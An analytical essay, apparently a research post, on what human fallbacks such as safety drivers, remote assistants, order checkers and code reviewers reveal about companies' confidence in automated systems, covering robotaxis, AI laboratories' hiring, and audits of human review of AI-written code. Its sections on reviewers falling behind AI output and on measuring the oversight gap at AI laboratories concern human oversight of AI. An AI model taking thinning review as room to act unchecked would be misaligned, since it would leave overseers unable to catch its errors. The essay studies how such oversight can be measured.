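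A harder problem is that a team might fail an audit of its understanding of code that works perfectly. Pausing the release would then gain nothing except that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues would accept that delay until someone makes a strong case that AI can safely improve itself without human oversight. The audits would still provide evidence about e, the share of failures that the human prevents, which staffing figures don't. A reviewer who can't explain a change is unlikely to spot what is wrong with it, so a high audit failure rate would imply that e is low.

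### Telling trust from overload

A lab that reviews less AI-written code because it has good reason to trust its agents should leave different evidence from one whose reviewers can't keep up.

| What to measure | Justified trust | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Human reading time per line | Falls on low-risk code but holds up on critical code | Falls on both |
| Share of deliberately planted bugs that reviewers catch | Steady as output grows | Lower when the queue is long |
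| Serious bugs found after release, per 1,000 changes | Steady or falling | Rising |
| Tests of the automated reviewer against people | Come before the cut in human reading | Come afterward, if at all |
| Human reading when output briefly drops | Stays low | Recovers |

The last row applies Samuelson's idea of watching the same chooser at different prices, with time in place of money. If the agents stop working for a day, engineers have more time to read a colleague's code, because there is less of it and less other work to do. Those who had skimmed for lack of time should start reading properly again, while those who had skimmed because they trusted the code have no reason to. No single row is conclusive. Bugs after release, for example, could rise because the agents had taken on harder work.

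On the published evidence, both explanations apply to Anthropic. People there were already struggling to keep up with Claude's output when the company adopted automated review, so overload probably prompted the change. Anthropic's tests then gave it some reason to trust the automated reviewer, and it seems to have kept people reviewing the code it considers critical. Its best-known review statistic doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after automated review began, but that includes the software's comments, so it could rise even if people stopped reading the code.

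OpenAI has published less about review, so its case is harder to judge. Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading laboratory publishes figures on how well its staff understand what agents produce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, but this doesn't guarantee that the data will be published. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

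## Hiring at AI laboratories and their forecasts of automation

AI laboratories can keep their code-review data private, but they have to advertise jobs publicly. Anthropic's leaders have forecast that AI will soon do most of a software engineer's work, while the company has kept hiring software engineers. Some commentators conclude that the leaders don't believe their own forecasts.

### Forecasts and the case for disbelief

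*Anthropic's SWE Hiring Up 188%*, an article from early 2026, collects a year of such statements.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" |
| May 2025 | Amodei (paraphrased) | Within one to five years, AI could wipe out half of junior office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% |
| November 2025 | Adam Wolff, engineer | Possibly by the first half of 2026, "software engineering is done" |
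| January 2026 | Amodei (paraphrased) | Models may do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months |
| February 2026 | Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code (paraphrased) | The job title may soon disappear |

The article contrasts these forecasts with a count by GrepJob, a hiring tracker, in which Anthropic's open software engineering positions rose by 188%. It advises programmers to watch companies' hiring budgets and ignore their chief executives' predictions. The 188% figure comes without a starting number or dates, so it could mean a rise from 50 openings to 144 or from 500 to 1,440.

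Most of the forecasts have been too early. Amodei's forecast of 90% was due eight months before May 2026, when Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was still somewhere above 80%. In August, people there were still directing and correcting most of the work. But a forecaster can be sincere and still be too optimistic. The article offers two explanations for the hiring, that executives exaggerate to sell their products and that AI makes engineers faster without replacing them. If the second is right, Anthropic could hire more engineers without anyone there doubting the forecasts.

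### Headcount and vacancies

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's IPO filing. The totals cover all staff, so they don't show how many of the new employees were engineers.

OpenAI's stated hiring plans changed direction within two months. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring* (Gairola, 2026) reports that Altman told a town hall on 26 January 2026 that the company was "planning to dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because AI let each employee do much more. On 21 March, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI would grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year, a 78% increase in nine months. That would be a slowdown only if the company had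 been planning to grow even faster.

OpenAI's hiring plans grew between January and March, more likely because its finances had improved than because its leaders had lost faith in AI. In January, Futurism suggested that OpenAI was slowing its hiring because it was losing billions of dollars a quarter. By the time of the March report, OpenAI had raised $110 billion. The slowdown described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) could lead the company to hire fewer people in 2027, even if its leaders' opinion of AI stays the same.

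Vacancies are a poor guide to how many people a company hires. OpenAI had roughly 700 openings in early March, judging from Epoch AI's finding that 21 openings made up 3% of the total. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a small job-tracking site, shows 749 on 21 August. To reach 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need to hire about 375 people a month, so if each listing produced one hire, the average listing would have to fill in under two months. Yet FirstIn lists several engineering roles that had been open for more than two years, and OpenAI may be hiring many people through each of them or none.

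### Epoch AI's analysis of job postings

The best public analysis of what the laboratories are hiring for is Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Epoch AI, 2026). It compares roles open in early March 2026 with those open a year earlier.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 17% → 31% | 18% → 28% |
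| Of these, technical roles that help customers adopt AI | 5% → 11% | 11% → 17% |
| Research, March 2026 only | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. OpenAI's reported plan to grow to 8,000 employees is consistent with this, since the new staff would include specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses use its tools, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026).

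Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Percentages can also hide changes in the number of openings. Roles outside sales fell from 83% to 69% of Anthropic's openings, but if the total doubled over the year, the number of openings outside sales still rose by about two thirds.

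The technical sales roles are more relevant to the forecasts than the total is. They have titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer", so a tracker that searches for the word "engineer" may count them as programmers. Denain and Hutcheson infer from the growth in these roles that customers struggle to make full use of the products. An AI that could do all of an engineer's work could presumably do much of its own installation, so this hiring is evidence that the companies did not expect that ability very soon. The evidence is modest, because a customer about to spend millions may want to talk to a person even if the AI could do the work.

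### Automating most of the work and hiring more people

Suppose an engineer costs $20,000 a month and completes one project a month. A company has 100 projects a month worth more than $20,000 each, so it employs 100 engineers. AI then takes over 80% of the work on each project, using $1,000 of computing. Each project now costs $5,000, including $4,000 of an engineer's time, and each engineer completes five a month.

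Many projects that were too expensive before are now worth doing. If the company has 700 projects a month worth more than $5,000, it needs 140 engineers, 40 more than it started with. If it has only 300, it needs 60. In general, if AI does a share *a* of each project, the company needs more engineers when the number of worthwhile projects grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *a*).

| Share of each project that AI does | Growth in projects that keeps every engineer busy |
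|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

Growth on this scale is unusual, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The number of worthwhile projects may not have grown in proportion, but if it did, Anthropic would have wanted more engineers even with 90% of each project automated.

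So the hiring is compatible with a sincere belief that AI will soon do most of an engineer's work. The bottom row is different, and Amodei's January forecast was "most or all". But even a company that expected to need no engineers in a year might hire one today. If recruiting and training her costs $60,000, and her work is then worth $30,000 a month more than her pay, the company recovers its money after two months. Hiring her shows only that the company expects engineers to be useful for at least that long, which nobody disputes.

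Amodei's warning about unemployment is even easier to reconcile with a growing staff, because it concerned the whole economy, and a company that sells automation can hire more people while its customers employ fewer.

### Cost, competition and reversibility

Staff are fairly cheap compared with computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. The increase in stock compensation alone accounts for $1.9 billion of the personnel figure, which leaves at most $1.25 billion for all other personnel expenses, or about a seventh of the computing bill. A company that spends this much on computing has little reason to risk delays by employing too few engineers.

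AI laboratories also compete for the same people. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes OpenAI's recruitment of a prominent researcher from Meta and the creator of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Such a hire has value even if the person's skills will soon be obsolete, because a competitor loses that person.

Hiring is also reversible, since American employers can usually dismiss people at short notice, though Altman clearly thinks this has drawbacks. He said in January that companies shouldn't "hire super aggressively" and then discover that they need fewer people because of AI.

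Computing contracts are much harder to escape, and Anthropic's spending on them supports its leaders' optimism. Tully puts the company's infrastructure contracts at $630 billion, of which 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. That would cover its personnel expenses for 70 years at the rate of early 2026. The contracts are stronger evidence of confidence than a few thousand jobs because they commit far more money. However, they show confidence in demand for Claude, which could come from helping engineers as easily as from replacing them.

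Anthropic's filing also contains a written commitment to "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets this as the core of the business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. Exaggerating in a prospectus is riskier than exaggerating on a podcast, as Presto's dealings with the SEC suggest, but a plan with no date is also hard to prove false.

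There are signs of sincerity at OpenAI as well. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that its chief scientist called for the whole industry to slow down on the day the company published its figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. An executive who privately thought AI progress was mostly hype would have little reason to do that. (It would cost OpenAI less than it sounds, if its rivals slowed down too.)

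### Which hiring facts would be more telling

If a laboratory expects AI to replace engineers, junior posts should be among the first it cuts, because employers take longest to recover the cost of training beginners and AI can most easily take over beginners' work. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that technical postings at leading American laboratories asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience in June 2026, compared with 1.6 years at six Chinese companies. Among postings that stated a figure, the averages were 5.5 and 3.4 years.

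The difference between American and Chinese hiring does not show that the American laboratories have already automated their junior engineers. Five of the six Chinese companies were recruiting for work on coding or programming agents, so they presumably know what such agents can do, and they were still hiring graduates. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the Chinese government, which urges universities to rely mainly on campus recruitment to find their graduates jobs. Their data also come from a single day, and a rise in the American figure over several years would be better evidence of automation, especially if it followed each improvement in the agents.

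The length of a commitment is better evidence of what a laboratory expects than its size. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's deal for computing from SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic is committed to only about $9 billion. Similarly, a laboratory that guaranteed new engineers four years' pay would show that it expected to need them for years, while a move to twelve-month contracts would suggest that it doubted this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the employment terms needed to settle the question.

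Jobs that consist only of checking AI output would be the most informative, but they are also the hardest to find. The nearest thing in Epoch AI's data is 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, such as labeling. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for labelers. Denain and Hutcheson explain that other laboratories also use many human labelers but tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly. Labelers mostly produce training data, so they aren't strictly a human fallback. But a laboratory could outsource its checkers just as easily, and they would then be missing from its job listings, as Amazon's reviewers in India would have been from a list of openings in Seattle.

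Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. At the earlier ratio, the company would have needed about 25,000 employees by the end of that year instead of the 5,300 it had. This suggests that it now needs far fewer people per dollar of revenue, although its headcount alone would suggest that it can't do without them.

Revenue is a rough measure of output, though. Fried's comparison of large technology companies puts the chipmaker Nvidia at $7.2 million in revenue per employee and the server maker Supermicro at $5.6 million. Both companies sell expensive hardware in a boom, and nobody takes their ratios as proof that they have automated their engineers. Completed projects per engineer, grouped by difficulty, would be a better measure.

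### Engineers compared with people who catch errors

A laboratory's decision to hire engineers is much weaker evidence of its private confidence than a decision to keep a safety driver or an order checker. If the stakes and the volume of work stay the same, there is less reason to pay someone to catch a system's errors as it becomes more reliable. But there can be either more or less reason to hire engineers, as in the example of 60 or 140 engineers, so an outsider who sees a laboratory hiring can't tell whether to raise or lower an estimate of its confidence.

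Some invented probabilities illustrate how hiring engineers could be weaker evidence of private doubt than paying people to check an AI system's outputs. Suppose an observer thinks a laboratory's leaders are equally likely to believe or disbelieve their own forecasts. If there is an 80% chance that leaders who believe them would still hire engineers, and a 95% chance that leaders who don't would, the hiring raises the probability of disbelief only from 50% to 54%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that a company would pay people to check every output if it distrusted its system, and a 40% chance if it trusted it. Paying for those checks raises the probability of distrust from 50% to 69%.

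The two kinds of evidence overlap because engineers now check AI-written code as part of their job. A laboratory's job postings would look the same whether it was hiring engineers mainly to write code or mainly to review it. Even a count of dedicated checkers would need to be divided by the amount of work they check. If a laboratory's AI produces eight times as much code with half as many errors per line, there are four times as many errors to catch, and the laboratory may hire more checkers even though it trusts each line more.

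## How the cases compare and what their signals predicted

Job listings are weaker evidence of private confidence than safety drivers or order checkers, but even the better signals failed to predict some outcomes. For each case, the table below gives a public claim, the fallback in place at about that time, and what a forecaster who knew only about the fallback would probably have concluded. The one new case involves Nuro, which writes the driving software for a robotaxi that Lucid builds for Uber (GeekRadar, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*, 2026).

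| Case | Public claim | Fallback | Who required it | Likely inference | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026: the cars do their own driving | 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars | Waymo | The cars depend on people, which will limit growth | About 4,000 cars by October, with few serious crashes |
| Cruise | January 2023: expansion as fast as safety allows | No drivers; one remote assistant per 15–20 cars | Cruise | The cars can drive alone but often need advice | California suspended its permit in October 2023 |
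| Tesla in Austin, 2025 | July 2025: half of Americans covered by year-end | A monitor in every car | Tesla | Still small and supervised at year-end | Still small and supervised at year-end |
| Tesla in Austin, 2026 | January 2026: rides with no monitor in the car | A following car at first, and remote operators | Tesla | Fast growth without monitors | Slow growth until summer, then fast |
| Nuro, Uber and Lucid | January 2026: public rides later that year | A safety driver in every car | California until May, then Nuro | The launch will be late | Empty-seat tests in November; launch moved to early 2027 |
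| Aurora | May 2025: driverless freight | An observer in the driver's seat | PACCAR | Aurora doubts its software | Aurora planned to drop the observer on another maker's trucks |
| Doctronic | January 2026: "autonomous AI" renews prescriptions | Doctors approving every renewal | Utah | The software needs checking | Doctors still approved every renewal seven months later |
| Military AI | February 2026: AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons | Human control as a contract term | Anthropic | Anthropic means it | The Pentagon signed with OpenAI |
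| Amazon | September 2023: technology like "magic" | 700 reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022 | Amazon | The system is not ready for large stores | Amazon removed it from large US stores in 2024 and kept it in small shops |
| Presto | August 2023: over 95% of orders without human intervention | Off-site agents on most or all orders | Presto | The software cannot take orders alone | Nasdaq suspended its shares in 2024 |
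| Nate | February 2020: 93–97% automated | Workers completing virtually every order (alleged) | Nate | There is no working AI | It closed in January 2023 |
| Code at Anthropic | May 2026: Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Engineers reading critical code and a sample of the rest | Anthropic | Anthropic trusts most of the code | By August, Claude led 26% of research and development work |
| Hiring at Anthropic | January 2026: AI may do most or all of an engineer's work within a year | A growing staff | Anthropic | Its leaders doubt the forecast | Still growing in September; the forecast runs to January 2027 |

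A forecaster could not have drawn some of these conclusions in time. The public learned about Cruise's staffing only after California suspended its permit, and about Presto's agents only after the SEC started investigating. Amazon is the exception among the companies that kept their checkers out of sight, because The Information published the review rate almost a year before Amazon removed the system from its large stores. For Aurora, Doctronic and military AI, no later event shows whether the system could have worked without the human.

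### Scoring two simple rules

Most of these inferences come from two rules of thumb: keeping a human fallback means the system is not ready, and removing it means the system is ready. For scoring these rules, a system counts as ready if it later did its job at roughly the scale its developer had planned.

The first rule was right about Cruise, Presto, Nate, Amazon's large stores and, in 2025, Tesla. It was wrong about Waymo and Amazon's small shops. Counting Amazon as half right, it scored four and a half out of six, but not all of these successes are evidence for the rule. Cruise's remote assistants had nothing to do with the crash, so the rule was right by luck. At Presto and (allegedly) Nate, people were doing the job themselves, and anyone who knew that could have predicted the outcome without the rule. Tesla's monitors were a real success for the rule, but only for about a year. A forecaster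 who still relied on it in July 2026 would have missed the growth that followed.

The first rule also fails where the law requires a human. The DSHR's Blog post *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026) described three sightings of Tesla's Cybercab in February, each with a person driving, and doubted that a two-seat robotaxi with a driver could make money. It surely couldn't, but the driver was there because California required one. Seven months later, Tesla had dozens of Cybercabs without steering wheels on Austin's streets.

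The second rule correctly predicted the outcome for Waymo but not for Cruise. It was eventually right about Tesla, but useless for predicting when. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* reported that the unmonitored fleet had peaked at eight cars, and that at least four of them had then not appeared for 30 days. Anyone who had taken the January rides as the start of rapid growth would have seemed wrong for several months.

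The two rules contradict each other for Waymo and Cruise. Both companies had removed the driver and kept remote assistants, so the first rule implies that neither was ready and the second that both were. In the summer of 2023, an outsider who knew exactly how both companies staffed their cars could not have used that information to tell which one was about to lose its permit.

The second rule works poorly for AI-written code, where reviewers may read less simply because they are short of time. It would count the thinner reviews that Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source projects as a large gain in the code's reliability.

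Both rules work better when they are limited to a particular kind of failure. Tesla used monitors to guard against sudden mistakes, so keeping them suggested that Tesla did not yet trust its cars to avoid those mistakes alone. Waymo's assistants mainly help cars that get confused or stuck, and the San Francisco power cut confirmed that Waymo needed them. In this narrower form, the first rule is also right about Waymo, but it no longer predicts whether Waymo can grow, which is what most forecasters want to know.

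### When staffing is informative

A human fallback is informative about a developer's confidence only if the developer chose it freely. Until May 2026, California required a person at the wheel of Nuro's Lucid cars, so the safety drivers became informative only after that. The state then gave Nuro a permit to test the cars without a driver in two counties, day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour, according to Electrek. Nuro kept its drivers for another six months, then removed them in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all within the area the permit had covered since May.

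So in May, Nuro probably did not trust its cars enough to run them empty. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that before removing the drivers, Nuro tested driverless cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, with staged pedestrian encounters and vehicles that ignored the right of way. But Nuro may have waited partly for new equipment, since the cars in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than the earlier ones (Kothari, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*). If so, the six months reveal how Nuro rated the old version, but little about how quickly its trust grew.

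Nuro also kept operators behind the wheel in Houston, where Texas law is looser. It may trust its cars less there, or it may be launching in one city at a time, since Houston is not due to open until later in 2027.

Even when a company freely chooses whether to keep a human fallback, its choice reveals little about its confidence in the system if someone else pays for the fallback, as Aurora did for PACCAR's observer, or if someone else bears the losses from failure.

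A staffing figure needs a stated unit, as the confusion over Cruise's workers showed. It also needs something to compare it with, such as Amazon's internal target for reviews. If there is no target, the figure can be compared with the developer's own earlier figures, as long as the work has stayed similar.

Finally, the human must have gone, and not just moved somewhere else. An empty driver's seat is a poor guide to this. The German company Vay delivers empty cars to customers in Las Vegas by remote driving, as Brad Ideas' *Tesla Deploys Robotaxis With Nobody In Them* points out. The post compares a self-driving car to a student with a driving instructor:

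1. The instructor has a full set of controls, like an ordinary safety driver.
2. The instructor sits in the passenger seat with a brake and can grab the wheel.
3. The instructor supervises from a distance, with sluggish controls.
4. The instructor watches from a distance and can only brake, perhaps late.
5. The instructor reads in the back seat and answers when the student asks for help.

The student has to be more capable at each step. Waymo's assistants are at the fifth step, and a car with nobody inside could be at the third, fourth or fifth. The blogger strongly suspects that every self-driving company watched its first empty cars remotely, as Cruise did, and thinks it would have been foolish not to. On this view, companies remove the driver gradually, and the first empty car is only one point in that process.

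Fleet size eventually helps to show whether a company has someone watching each car full time. Watching one car full time costs about as much as employing a safety driver, so few companies could afford to do it for thousands of cars. Waymo's 70 assistants could have watched just over 2% of its 3,000 cars at once. Outsiders had counted only 54 unmonitored Teslas in Austin by August 2026, and Tesla could have watched all of them.

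Amazon's review rate and the share of Presto's orders that needed an agent come closest to meeting all these conditions, and neither company volunteered its figure.

### How long robotaxis keep their drivers

Robotaxi companies usually test with a safety driver, then without one, before they offer driverless rides to the public. The dates of these steps provide a base rate, though from very few cases.

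| Company | Testing with safety drivers | Testing without them | Public rides without an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Austin | By April 2025 | December 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Nuro, Bay Area | December 2025 | 24 November 2026 | January–March 2027 (planned) |

Tesla took at least seven months to go from supervised tests to empty cars, and Nuro took just under twelve. Tesla began public rides about a month later, and Nuro expects that step to take one to four months.

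The starting dates are a little uncertain. Good Judgment Open's forecasting question *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) notes that Tesla announced in April 2025 that it had been testing supervised rides with employees, so those tests began before then. Kothari dates Nuro's supervised tests from January 2026, but Chowdhry's *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (2026) reported on 6 January that they had begun in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025) reported that people were still driving the cars manually in late October 2025.

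Both intervals understate how long the technology took to develop, because Tesla and Nuro had worked on their software for years before these tests. The pioneers took far longer. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in early 2020 Waymo still had an operator at the wheel in at least 90% of its rides around Phoenix.

These few cases suggest at most that a company with mature software might need about a year to stop using drivers in a new car or a new city. By the arithmetic used for Doctronic's 250 reviews, two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. Both companies are also in the table because they removed their drivers. A company that never does so has no removal date and is left out of the calculation, as was Uber's earlier self-driving program, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

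The first public ride is also too early an endpoint for most forecasts. Tesla took about six more months to remove the monitors from the rest of its Austin cars. Cruise lost its permit sixteen months after it began charging for driverless rides.

Nuro's continued use of safety drivers gave some warning of its delay. In June 2026, the partners still planned to open in the Bay Area that year. They announced the new date on the same day as the first tests without safety drivers. A forecaster who noticed in early November that every car still had a safety driver could therefore have doubted the old date a few weeks before the companies dropped it. This is a modest success, because the delay is probably only a few months.

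### Forecasting questions that used staffing

Forecasting sites asked many questions about Tesla's launch, and some mentioned its staffing, mostly as background or as part of the definition of success. Good Judgment Open, for example, described the safety drivers but asked about the number of cities. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required rides without a safety driver and resolved to "No" in July 2025. On Polymarket, where people had bet $7.2 million on a June launch, the probability fell to 2% for a reason unrelated to the monitors. Hetzner (2025) explains in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* that the service didn't qualify because it was open only to invited riders.

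One question did treat staffing as evidence. Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) asked whether Tesla's cars could drive themselves unsupervised in at least some conditions. Its rules included the first rule of thumb almost word for word. If there was a backup driver, the author would "presume that it's because interventions are still needed", even if the driver never intervened.

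Tesla then put its monitors in the passenger seat, which nobody had anticipated, so the author had to refine the rule. It now depended on whether the monitor could brake in real time or only ask the car to stop when it was safe, rather than on whether a monitor was in the car. The author added that removing the monitors only after installing a much larger AI model would suggest the earlier software had not been ready.

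The traders disagreed about what Tesla's use of monitors showed. One argued that Tesla would not take wild risks, so it must have needed them. The author replied that a person with a touchscreen is too slow to prevent the worst crashes. By then a few cars were running without monitors, which the author thought made it more plausible that the monitors had never been critical to safety. In the spring of 2026 "Yes" was trading at 11%, but the traders also had crash data and fleet counts, so the price does not show how much the staffing influenced them.

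The author soon became more favorable to Tesla, mostly because of what the human operators had done, which was better evidence than whether a monitor was in the car. *Teslapologetics* (2026), from the author's newsletter AGI Friday, reviews newly released details of 17 incidents over roughly two million miles in Austin and counts five or six in which Tesla was at fault. Remote operators were driving in two of the 17, and one drove the car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. The author reasoned that if the operators were that inept, Tesla was probably not using them to fake autonomy. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey also suggested this.

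None of these questions tested whether forecasters who looked at staffing did better than those who ignored it.

### Which cases become public

Outsiders rarely learn about fallbacks from companies that are doing well. Most of the staffing figures in the first table became public only after a crash, a leak, an investigation or a senator's questions.

This makes the first rule look better than it is. Suppose 100 companies quietly rely on human checkers, and half later automate the work and half fail. If half of the failures become public but only a tenth of the successes do, outsiders hear about 25 failures and five successes. The rule that a retained human means the system is not ready will then seem right 83% of the time, although it is right only half the time.

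The second rule has the opposite problem, because companies tend to announce when they remove a human and keep quiet if they bring one back. Musk announced Tesla's first rides without monitors himself, while the apparent halving of the unmonitored fleet came to light through a volunteer's tracking website. (Aurora did announce its observer's move to the driver's seat, to its credit.)

The staffing at Cruise, Presto and Nate became widely known only once they were in trouble, so leaving out those three cases roughly corrects the first rule's score. The rule was right about Tesla in 2025, wrong about Waymo and half right about Amazon, which is no better than chance.

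## What an auditor or regulator could measure

The most direct way to learn about a company's human fallbacks would be to ask how often people step in. In February 2026 Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox this question. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

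Their reasons differed. Waymo and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora's Interiano wrote that the frequency "varies" and offered a private briefing on anything sensitive. Nuro's lawyer, James Owens, wrote that a detailed public answer could create security vulnerabilities, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the company's rate keeps changing as its software improves, and that without standard definitions the companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

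Trade secrecy is a reason to keep figures from competitors, but companies can give them to regulators in confidence. Waymo objected specifically to putting its figures in a letter that could become public, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways of meeting the senator's concerns. Some of the information Waymo wants to protect is already public in California's data on assisted stops. Nuro's security argument might justify withholding a shift-by-shift roster, but not a quarterly average, which is of no use to a hacker.

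May Mobility's reason is the best of these, and the answers to another of Markey's questions illustrate it. He asked how long a person takes to begin responding to a car's request. Most of the companies that gave precise figures reported one-way signal times, such as 200 milliseconds for Nuro and 300 milliseconds from Motional's cars to its staff. Those figures leave out the time a request waits for a free person, which grew during the San Francisco power cut. A regulator can solve this by writing the definition itself.

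### What Motional and Zoox disclosed

Samuel Wempe, who handles government relations for the robotaxi company Motional, told Markey that about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles. Better lane changes and avoidance have since cut that share to about 6%.

These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how often the cars need help. Suppose Motional's cars needed help 100 times per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them because of obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, obstacle requests must have fallen to 0.6 and the total to 10.6, a drop of 89%. If obstacle requests stayed at 90, the total must have risen to 1,500. Motional's explanation makes something like the first case far more likely, but Motional could have removed the doubt by also reporting the total. Markey's office also notes that Motional's cars typically had a person on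 board, who may have dealt with some problems before remote staff did.

Zoox gave no numbers, but it explained what it does when its remote staff are overloaded. Christopher Nalevanko, its general counsel, wrote that the company monitors how busy they are and "will reduce robotaxi availability", bring in more staff or move work to another center if needed. Zoox loses fares when it cuts service, so every hour of reduced service would be stronger evidence than the promise itself that Zoox doesn't want its cars to run without prompt help. A regulator could ask how busy the staff must be before Zoox cuts service, and for how many hours it has done so. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged.

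### California's disengagement reports

California has already tried publishing an intervention rate. For about a decade, the DMV required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement was a switch to manual driving because the technology had failed or the safety driver had to take over to keep the car operating safely. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

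In the reports for 2019, Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219. The year before, Baidu had reported one disengagement every 206 miles. Its new figure came from six disengagements in 108,300 miles, which is consistent with a true rate from one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000. So chance alone could have put Baidu ahead of Waymo.

Under the definition, each company decided which takeovers safety had required. Waymo used simulations to help it decide, and a company whose simulations ruled out fewer takeovers, or that ran none, would have counted differently. Companies also chose their own routes, so one could drive quiet suburban streets in California and do its difficult testing in another state, where the miles and disengagements did not count. The reports covered only testing, so they excluded driverless services once they opened to the public.

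The ranking also gave companies a reason to discourage their safety drivers from taking over, which is the last thing a regulator should want.

In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement counts with reports of system failures, immobilized cars and hard braking, which would add to the Public Utilities Commission's data on stopped robotaxis. These events can happen with or without a driver in the seat. Companies also have less discretion over what counts as one, because a stopped car blocks a lane whatever the company thinks the cause was. Comparisons between companies still depend on where each one drives.

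### An audit of Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo has gone further than its competitors in letting outsiders inspect its remote staff. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited the program. The auditors reviewed training and how Waymo applied it, and watched the work at a site for several days. According to McNamara's letter to Markey, they also covered cybersecurity and checked whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They found that Waymo followed the best practice published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

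Checking what kind of help the agents give was useful, but Waymo's account of the audit includes no request rate, staffing ratio, response times or error rate. Waymo's competitors also helped write the standard. Interiano told Markey that Aurora had "led the charge" to create the definitions.

About six weeks after the announcement, the San Francisco power cut left Waymo's agents with a queue of requests they could not clear. The audit may still have been right about everything it checked, since agents can be well trained and follow good procedures but be too few to handle a surge. To find out whether there are enough agents, an auditor would have to simulate a surge, for example by sending their system as many requests as it would get if every car in a large city asked for help within ten minutes.

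### Measuring oversight at AI laboratories

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people are overseeing it. The paper focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Four of the measures directly concern people's work.

| Measure | What the laboratory would record | Feasibility | Main weakness |
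|---|---|---|---|
| Time allocation | Share of researchers' time spent on each activity, including review of AI output | Moderate | Misses mental effort |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority | Moderate to high | Changes for many other reasons |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from policy |
| Retrospectives | Defects in AI-written work, by how people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Some defects never come to light |

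How researchers divide their time comes closest to measuring what a laboratory spends on human fallbacks. Software would track this by using AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen, separating time spent instructing an agent from time spent reviewing its output. Employees may reasonably dislike this. Headcount is easier to collect but less useful, for much the same reason that job postings are.

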